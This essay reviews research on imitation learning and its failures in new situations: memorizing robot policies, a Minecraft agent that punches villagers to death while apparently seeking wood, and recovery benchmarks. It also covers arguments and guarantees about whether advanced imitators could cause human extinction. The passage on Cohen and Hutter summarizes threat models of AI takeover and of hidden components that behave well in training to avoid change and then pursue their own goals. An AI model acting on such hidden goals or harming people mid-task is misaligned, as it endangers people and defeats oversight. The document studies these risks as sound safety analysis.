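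When a policy replays a recorded movement, both the individual actions and their sequence are human, because an operator once made exactly that movement. But a person would not respond to a picture of a cat by reaching for a cup. Replaying can work well when the scene is familiar. On small datasets, a lookup table that found the most similar recorded image and replayed its movement did about as well as the Diffusion Policy. The table can also raise an alarm when no recorded image is similar enough.

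Thirty demonstrations is a tiny dataset, and He and colleagues think much larger ones may lead to real generalization. In a toy problem, their large network memorized 20 points from the outline of a star but learned the whole outline from 100,000. But robot models trained on far more data than the cup policy also seem to memorize. Recent models succeed more than 90 percent of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a harder version that changes one thing at a time, such as where the objects start, attributes those scores largely to rote memorization. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that most models were fragile when the camera or the robot's state changed, and that almost all ignored the written instruction.

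An average score can hide this problem. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that some of the changes in *LIBERO-PRO* affect only the look of the objects or the wording of the instruction, so a model that replays a memorized movement still passes those tests. *RageVLA* trained its policy on generated demonstrations in which every object had a random position and orientation. As test objects moved further from their usual places, this policy's performance fell much more slowly than that of π0.5, the pretrained model that did well with few demonstrations in Cowling's study. The more varied training data included states close to some that no one had demonstrated.

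### Acting competently on a misreading

A policy can also apply a skill to the wrong object. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, tested for this in OpenAI's Minecraft agent. Image models often recognize objects by incidental features, so they asked whether the agent would mistake something brown under green leaves for a tree. They tested it on villagers, the game's computer-controlled inhabitants, some of whom wear brown. The agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but the villagers ran away and it turned to other things. The team then fenced in a villager with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30 percent of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

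After cloning, OpenAI had trained the tested agent with reinforcement learning, for more than 230,000 hours of game time, to obtain a diamond pickaxe. That task begins with collecting wood, and the agent ordinarily starts an episode by going to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. The reinforcement learning may well have strengthened a tendency to attack anything that looks like a trunk. The experiment doesn't show how often the clone alone would have attacked the villager.

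Jucys and colleagues call the agent's attack on the villager goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. It could equally be a mistake of perception, since the agent was probably trying to get wood, as OpenAI intended. Either way, it pressed the keys that a player presses to chop down a tree, in the right order, but a player would have seen that the "trunk" was a villager. A robot with a saw that made the same mistake could kill someone.

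Unlike freezing, this failure looks like purposeful work, so an operator watching for a stalled machine would miss it. The agent's probability of attacking did offer a clue, since it is often above 99.99 percent when a real tree stands in front of the agent. In a preliminary test, the team let the agent attack only when that probability was above 99 percent, and it left the villager alone. It also chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but the rule then left it stuck trying to dig through grass, so it couldn't finish its task.

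A later instruction-following agent, built on OpenAI's, made loosely similar mistakes. *STEVE-1* (2023) reports that when its developers showed the agent a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. They also noticed that such errors became less common with scale. When they asked a model trained on less data to look up and punch a tree for wood, it often looked into the air and punched nothing, whereas a model trained on more data walked to a tree first. This somewhat supports the view that more data brings behavior closer to what people would do, although the developers did not measure the relationship closely.

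The strongest evidence on the other side comes from repeating the training. Jucys and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one trained agent. *MultiSTEVE-1s* reports on 140, all made by fine-tuning OpenAI's agent to follow instructions with the method from *STEVE-1*, a form of behavioral cloning. The settings stayed the same and only the randomness in training varied. The resulting agents were about equally capable on familiar tasks, but in one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5 percent of the time and another nearly 50 percent.

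Some training runs differed at the start only in the least significant bit of a single weight, yet their agents ended up acting nearly as differently from one another as agents that began with different weights and saw different random data. All the versions shared whatever the original agent had learned from rewards, so their differences arose during cloning.

These agents are real counterparts to policies A, B and C. Two of them can differ as widely as killing villagers 5 percent and 50 percent of the time, though most pairs may well be closer. But a developer who trains one such agent can't tell from its ordinary play whether it kills villagers rarely or half the time.

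### Ordinary actions in an order nobody would choose

In another test, Jucys and colleagues started the agent with enough logs to make a crafting table. It ran around, opened its inventory, moved the mouse to the logs, picked them up, dropped them, and went off to find trees to chop. Players often do each of these things, but they don't throw away wood when they need it. The agent dropped the logs this way on the first try, before the team had started recording, and did it again only after more than 500 further episodes. In most of the other episodes, it used the logs sensibly. A tester who watched a dozen episodes would probably miss this behavior.

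Like Cowling's frozen arm, a policy that has to choose between two equally good options can match people frame by frame and still fail. Suppose players often stand midway between two trees, and half of them turn left and half turn right. A player who has begun to turn left keeps turning left. But a policy that chooses afresh 20 times a second, with the same odds, may not be able to tell from the picture which way it has begun to turn. In that case, the chance that it makes the same choice for a whole second is about one in 500,000, so it will almost certainly jitter between the trees.

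In practice, the image on the screen usually determines what the agent does. When the team placed the agent between two villagers under leaves, it went for each villager in about half of roughly 100 runs, presumably because turning towards one brings that villager closer to the middle of the screen. In several runs it ran past both towards trees further away, and in one it turned round and left.

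### Recovering

The team remarks that dropping the logs had one advantage, since it returned the agent to a familiar situation. A policy that reliably returned to familiar situations in more sensible ways would be much easier to trust.

In one small test of recovery, Jucys and colleagues fed the agent 128 frames of pure red, enough to fill its whole memory. When the normal picture returned, the agent's probability of attacking the tree in front of it was back to almost 100 percent within a few frames. Its camera choices, which had been less certain from the start, took much longer to return to normal. The tree was still in plain view, so the agent didn't need its memory to choose its next action.

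Robots have had more systematic tests. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, assembled 2,000 situations in which a simulated robot had gone wrong partway through a task, for example by losing its grip or pushing an object out of place. They tested each policy by replaying the actions that led to a situation, then letting the policy continue with the original instruction. They tested six policies on each of two simulation platforms, LIBERO and RoboTwin, with 200 situations per platform.

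On LIBERO, all six policies succeeded at least 85 percent of the time from a normal start. When they started from situations where something had already gone wrong, the best of them, π0.5, succeeded 64.4 percent of the time. UnifoLM, which had the highest score from a normal start, fell from 98.8 percent to 48.0. Performance also depended on when the mistake happened. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA recovered in 86 percent of cases where the robot was badly positioned while approaching an object, but in only 22 percent where it was badly positioned while putting one down. The robot can often fix a bad approach by approaching again, but it has to correct the later mistake while holding the object.

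All the RoboTwin situations came from the failed runs of four policies, so Li and colleagues could compare how well each policy recovered from its own failures with how well other policies recovered from the same points.

| Policy that failed | Situations | Its own success on the second attempt | Best success by another policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 17.8% | 58.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 19.8% | 70.3% |
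| SmolVLA | 83 | 17.3% | 61.5% |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15.2% | 67.3% |

Part of this gap arises because the team chose states from which the original policy had never recovered, so it was bound to do badly there, while the other policies faced no such selection. Even so, the states were often not especially difficult. Each policy's mistakes had led it to states where it, in particular, did badly. Choosing the best policy for each state in hindsight would have given a 95.6 percent success rate on RoboTwin, though that figure is inflated because the team had discarded states from which their reference policies almost never recovered.

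Rewinding π0.5 to 30 steps before the trouble raised its success rate on the simulated benchmark LIBERO from 64.4 to 74.0 percent. Rewinding only when a trained monitor detected that a run was going wrong raised it to 77.0 percent. Outside a simulator, some mistakes, such as spilling a drink, can't be undone. Another approach left the robot where it was and gave control for 30 steps to a second controller trained on other policies' successful recoveries. This raised the success rate to 71.2 percent, or 75.5 percent with the monitor.

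The benchmark scores success, so it doesn't show whether the robots recovered as a person would. It does allow a partial comparison with people, because in 31 of the LIBERO test situations an operator created the problem on purpose and then finished the task by remote control. Li and colleagues report that such situations were hard for most policies, though recovery was easier for the operator, who knew what had gone wrong. The benchmark also gives little information about harm, because the team left out failed runs with erratic movement or irreversible damage to the task.

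Policies recover better when their training data contains recoveries. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes tests with two real robot arms that prepared vegetables, folded towels, tidied a desk and poured liquids. Policies trained by imitation did worse when the testers disturbed the scene. The developers added recoveries that operators had performed by remote control, but the first 50 per task brought no consistent gain over an earlier stage of the policy's training. After they collected four times as many for two of the tasks, average success on those tasks was 45 points above π0.5 in undisturbed runs and 55 points above it in disturbed ones. Both figures are rough because each task had only ten trials, and the policy differed from π0.5 in training method as well as data. The robots were also no longer in undemonstrated states, since operators had shown them how to recover from similar mistakes.

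## What can be guaranteed about imitation in new situations

Tests on robots and Minecraft agents cover only the unfamiliar states that somebody thought to try, but a guarantee would have to cover all of them. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation makes the worst outcome unlikely wherever it is used. Other researchers prove narrower results, and those that still hold when the environment changes are for policies that can ask a person or stop.

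### Extinction as a poor imitation

The argument by Cohen and Hutter that advanced imitators would very likely not cause human extinction has four steps:

1. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one.
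4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it probably won't do this.

They conclude that regulators can treat imitators more lightly than systems that plan far ahead to achieve a goal.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator using its abilities for something other than imitation. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that a component making those choices would predict best if it first took over the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected a computation, so the simplest account of their effects includes nothing else. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described a component that behaves well in training to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal in use. Cohen and Hutter answer that it has no reason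 to form beliefs about anything beyond the next training update. They also expect training to gradually remove it, since all it does is approve another component's imitation, though they admit that this depends on the network's design.

David Krueger (2019) worried that a learner might settle on "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would". The reply is that the recordings are inconsistent with the simpler rule, since no person has ever pursued a goal by taking over the world. Yudkowsky's second objection (2023) is that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is a bit lazy, and that a system can work out a plan internally without carrying it out.

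The other two objections are more exotic. Paul Christiano (2016) imagined a predictor that gives significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will slip in a damaging "mistake" at the right moment. Cohen and Hutter think a simpler hypothesis is that the data come directly from the world those beings would be copying. Gwern Branwen (2022) imagined a text imitator that takes itself to be a character in a story about an AI that conquers the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work, so an imitation of that author couldn't either.

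Neither the objections nor the replies discuss covariate shift or compounding errors. The reply to Hubinger comes closest because it distinguishes training from use, but it covers only how training affects a hidden component. Cohen and Hutter describe the trained network as predicting human actions "in arbitrary contexts" but don't discuss whether its accuracy might vary between contexts.

The argument therefore depends on what "imitates well" means in the fourth step. Low error on recordings isn't enough, because policies that match every recorded frame can do very different things elsewhere. The imitator has to resemble people over whole runs in the circumstances where it is used, and its use may create those circumstances. For example, no recording shows how a person behaves as one of a million fast copies. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly argues that imitators managing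 other imitators would probably realize what they were, which would put them far outside their training data.

Another reason to doubt that compounding errors would lead to a takeover is that gaining control of humanity would require a long series of competent actions, and many of the cloned policies tested so far responded to trouble by freezing, repeating themselves or falling back on typical actions. This argument differs from Cohen and Hutter's but supports the same conclusion, and it gets weaker as systems get more capable. A policy can also make a mistake without losing its skills, as the Minecraft agent did when it applied its chopping skill to a villager and punched the villager to death.

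### From whole runs to rare events

Resemblance over whole runs can be made precise. Let E be anything that either happens or doesn't happen during a run, such as the car mounting the pavement. Write P(E) for its probability when the cloned policy acts and Q(E) for its probability when the expert acts in the same environment. Then

√P(E) ≤ √Q(E) + D

where D is the Hellinger distance between the policy's runs and the expert's, the quantity that training with the logarithmic loss keeps small. The proof has three steps:

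1. D² is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs. The terms for runs in which E happens therefore add up to at most D², because the other terms can't be negative.
2. List the values of √P for the runs in which E happens, and treat them as the coordinates of a point. Its distance from the origin is √P(E), because the squares of the coordinates add up to P(E). The values of √Q give a second point, at a distance of √Q(E) from the origin.
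3. By step 1, the two points are at most D apart. The first can therefore be at most D further from the origin than the second.

Foster and colleagues define D as the sum above. *Learning When to Stop* defines it as half that sum, so the last term becomes √2 · D. The figures below use Foster and colleagues' definition.

Suppose D is 0.01 and people cause a certain kind of accident once in a million runs. The square root of one in a million is 0.001, so √P(E) is at most 0.011 and P(E) is at most 0.000121. The policy could therefore cause the accident in up to about 1.2 runs in ten thousand, which is 121 times the human rate. With the halved definition, the same D would allow up to about 2.3 runs in ten thousand.

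The next table adds the number of recorded runs that Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires for each value of D. It uses the same small class of e¹⁰⁰ policies as the earlier example and a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails.

| D | Recorded runs required | Highest rate if people never do it | Highest rate if people do it once in a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20,600 | 1 in 100 | 1.02 in 100 |
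| 0.01 | 2.06 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 206 million | 1 in a million | 4 in a million |

If a run is one day, the lifelogging proposal's 1,000 volunteers would supply about 1.8 million runs in five years, close to the middle row. This comparison is generous because one person's days aren't independent of each other, and any network that could learn from the footage would belong to a far larger class.

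For something no person has ever done, such as taking control of humanity, Q(E) is zero and the limit is D². If D is 0.01, that limit is 100 runs in a million. Close imitation on average therefore can't rule out such runs, though this is no reason to expect any.

A better proof based on D alone can't improve the limit much either. A policy could copy the driver perfectly except that, in one run in ten thousand, it does something no driver would do. Its D would be almost exactly 0.01, and a judge would need to watch about 10,000 of its runs, on average, to tell it from the driver. Cohen and Hutter are right that a takeover would be easy to tell from human behavior, but a policy capable of one could still look human in nearly every run before that.

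### When the environment changes

Like the quadratic bound, the inequality compares the policy and the expert in one environment. At a roundabout built after the recordings were made, the policy reaches states that weren't included when D was measured, so a small D on the old streets doesn't limit what the policy does there. *Learning When to Stop* describes the extreme case, in which the expert's states in the old and new environments don't overlap at all, and even unlimited recordings from the old one can't determine what the expert would do in the new one.

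A milder change affects only how often familiar conditions occur. If no condition becomes more than ten times as common, the policy's accident rate rises at most tenfold, from 1.2 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. But a condition that was rare in the recordings can become much more common than that. Suppose it snowed on one recorded drive in 10,000, and the clone handles every snowy drive in a way the driver never would but matches the driver perfectly on all the others. Its D is only about 0.014, but in a town where it always snows, it would go wrong on every drive.

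### What an uncertain imitator has to allow

A learner that tracks several possible policies can at least detect when they disagree. One such learner, the Bayesian imitator, starts with a list of policies the expert might be following and gives each a weight, called its prior. Each time it observes the expert act, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It acts according to the weighted average of the policies.

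The three steering policies agreed within 30 centimeters of the lane center, but at one meter A turned the wheel back firmly, B turned it back gently and C went straight ahead. If each begins with a third of the weight, each still has a third after any number of careful drives, because all three predicted every action equally well. So when a gust pushes the car a meter to one side, the imitator goes straight ahead one time in three.

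Cohen et al. (2024) argued that an uncertain Bayesian imitator must allow for odd actions in unprecedented settings. In the steering example, the imitator can't rule out C because the recordings don't contain the information needed to do so.

The prior determines how much weight the odd actions get. A common choice halves a policy's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it. Cohen and Hutter use a similar idea against Krueger's objection, calling a model that acts like a person in most contexts and differently in a few special ones "curiously cumbersome". If such an exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the policy containing it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the policy without it. This prior gives little weight to policies with elaborate exceptions, such as a plan to seize power on a certain date, but it does little to reduce the weight of C, since "go straight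 ahead outside the usual range" is about as short a rule as A's or B's.

Odd actions matter more when a later stage of training rewards success and restrains the policy only with a penalty for departing from the imitator, as in OpenAI's training of its Minecraft agent. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a policy that always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability p has a penalty of log(1/p). The penalty would be 1.1 for going straight ahead at one meter, compared with 13.8 for an action to which the imitator gives a one-in-a-million probability. So the penalty is weakest in new situations, where the imitator's predictions of what a person would do are least certain.

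### Asking a person

When the commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that the plan seemed to assume a solution to distributional shift, the poster described a version that keeps learning during use. At each step, the system estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the person does next. If the estimate is above a threshold ε, the person acts, and otherwise the system imitates them. With the car a meter off course, the driver's next action would show which of A, B and C was right, so the system would leave that action to the driver.

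The poster also guarantees that whenever the system acts for itself, the divergence between the person's true policy and the weighted average is less than ε divided by the weight of the true policy. If ε is 0.01 and the true policy has a third of the weight, the divergence is below 0.03. In the discussion, the commenter points out that a fast imitator would see far more than the people it consults could read. The poster concedes that the people might have time to review only the last 100 or so actions and observations. The poster also drops the idea that the system could learn new skills from a textbook.

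Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, develop a more cautious rule and prove results about it. They assume nothing about the environment, which may change over time and never has to restart. Earlier theory assumed repeated runs of fixed length, which they compare to giving a driving agent a new car after every crash. They are interested in an agent that has only one car. Their system works like this:

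1. Give every policy in a list a prior weight, and update the weights only on actions that the person chose.
2. Rank the policies by weight. Keep each policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it. Take the action with that probability.
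4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, let the person choose the action.

Suppose the system keeps two policies for a car approaching a yellow light. One brakes 70 percent of the time and carries on 30 percent of the time, and the other does each half the time. The system takes each action at the lower of the two rates, so it brakes 50 percent of the time, carries on 30 percent of the time and asks the driver the remaining 20 percent. With A, B and C at one meter from the center, every action has probability zero under at least one policy, so the system always asks. Following the weighted average, the car would have gone straight ahead a third of the time.

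The rule works because the kept policies should include the true one. As long as they do, the system never takes an action by itself more often than the person would. If θ is the probability of asking, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as if the person were acting, including when the system asks. An action the person would never take therefore has probability zero. For the claim about extinction, this is a far stronger guarantee than the limit of D², and it also holds in a new environment.

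Over a long run, however, the factors of 1 + θ multiply. If the system asked 1 percent of the time throughout a run of 1,200 steps, the product would be about 150,000, so this simple argument would give little assurance about events that are merely rare. Cohen and colleagues therefore also prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. Their main theorem gives an upper limit on how likely any event is under the imitator if it would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout. The theorem depends on a condition that they show holds with high probability.

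One illustration of the method uses an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic setting. Each client has a fixed probability for each feature, either one third, two thirds or 1, which gives about half a million possible policies. A client quits on finding strong evidence that the choices don't follow those probabilities. No client quit in any of 20 runs of 32,768 time steps. Each run had roughly 12,300 requests, and the imitator asked the agent to handle about 487 of them on average, or about 4 percent.

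In the toy example, the list contains the agent's true policy by design. For a real person, the theory assumes a finite or infinite list that includes their policy, such as every computer program that runs within a certain time. No one could work through such a list in practice. The programmers also have to set α a few orders of magnitude below the true policy's prior weight, which they can only estimate.

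A practical version might replace the list with several trained networks and ask for help when they disagree, as some of the robot systems described earlier do. This works only if the networks make different mistakes. Separately trained networks do seem to differ sometimes in unfamiliar situations, as the 140 Minecraft agents did in how often they killed villagers, but networks trained on the same footage could also agree confidently on the wrong action.

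Asking for help also requires someone to be available whenever the system runs, and to act in time. This is harder for a car heading for a barrier than for an email assistant, which can wait an hour for an answer. Unlike someone labeling footage afterwards, the person sees their action take effect immediately, so they have the same stake in the outcome as during the original recordings. But a driver asked to take over on black ice may panic.

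### Stopping before a mistake

*Learning When to Stop* (May 2026) deals with a policy that can't ask questions during use but can stop. The learner has recordings of an expert's states and actions in a training environment, and recordings of the same expert's states, without the actions, in the new environment. For the cloned car, the first set might be drives on the old streets with the steering logged, and the second might be dashcam footage from a new city with no steering data. Actions may have completely different effects in the two environments.

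The learner produces a policy and a stopping time. The stopping time is a rule that decides at each step, using only the run so far, whether to stop before taking the next action. The result has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: in the training environment, the policy stops before the end in at most a small fraction of runs.
- Soundness: in the new environment, its expected cost up to the point where it stops is at most slightly more than the expert's cost up to the point where the same rule would have stopped the expert.

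A policy that always stops immediately meets the second condition and is useless. One that never stops meets the first and may be dangerous.

For experts who always take the same action in the same state, the method collects every policy that matches all the recorded actions. It picks one to drive and a small set of others as validators. The car keeps going as long as every validator would take the same action as the driving policy, and stops at the first disagreement. If A drives and B and C are validators, the car drives normally within 30 centimeters of the center and stops before A's firm correction at one meter, even if that correction would have been right.

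A small set of validators is enough because another policy is unlikely to disagree with the driving policy before any validator does. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool of policies, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree on any drive. The challenger is therefore first with probability at most 1/(K + 1), which is 1 percent with 99 validators. A theorem from game theory then shows that there is a way of choosing validators at random that works about as well against every policy in the pool, including the expert's own. The method needs the footage from the new city to find the drives on which the policies would disagree.

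The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the method needs much more data than cloning does in an unchanged environment. Suppose the class again has e¹⁰⁰ policies, the guarantee has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the company has a million logged drives from the old streets and a million unlogged ones from the new city. With the method's tolerance set to 0.05, the theorem limits stopping on the old streets to 5.6 percent of drives. In the new city, it limits the extra cost before stopping to about 19 percent of the largest cost a drive can have. Foster and colleagues' guarantee gives a limit of 8.3 percent with only 10,000 drives, but it applies only if the environment doesn't change.

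If a run's cost is 1 when the policy does something no person would do and 0 otherwise, the probability of such an action before the car stops is at most 19 percent. Plain cloning has no such limit in this environment, but 19 percent is a weak limit for rare disasters. For experts who vary their actions, *Learning When to Stop* adds up the small differences between policies along a run and stops when the total passes a threshold. With such experts, halving both error limits takes at least eight times as many logged recordings in the worst case, even if a run has only one step.

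The paper tests a simplified version of the method on a simulated moon lander. The training environment had no wind, while the new one had a sideways wind and a stronger push at the start. The expert was a neural-network controller that could land in the wind. Each of 20 trials used 30 logged runs and 30 unlogged ones, with three validators. When the policy stopped, the expert took over. As the threshold rose, handovers quickly fell almost to zero in calm conditions but fell much more slowly in the wind. At a suitable threshold, the method could therefore detect the change without interrupting many normal landings. The theorem doesn't cover the simplified version, because it chose its validators by sampling plausible policies and picking those that disagreed most with the one in control.

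The main drawback is that an expert has to visit the new environment first. Dashcam footage makes this easy for a new city. The method also has a version for footage recorded by different drivers, provided that some policy in the class behaves much like each group in its own city. But nobody can record in advance how a person drives through an unforeseen flood, so the method has no footage with which to choose its validators, and its guarantee doesn't apply.

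The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the policy will stop in the new environment. *Learning When to Stop* can bound this only by adding a term for how much the expert's states differ between the two environments. If the expert visits entirely different states in each, that term is 1 and the policy may stop at the first step every time.

The soundness condition also excludes any cost after the policy stops, so a car that halts in the middle lane of a motorway can satisfy it. In a second version, the expert takes over when the policy stops, and the condition covers the cost of the whole trip, including any that results from handing over in a state from which even the expert can't recover. This version requires a driver who is ready to take the wheel at any moment.
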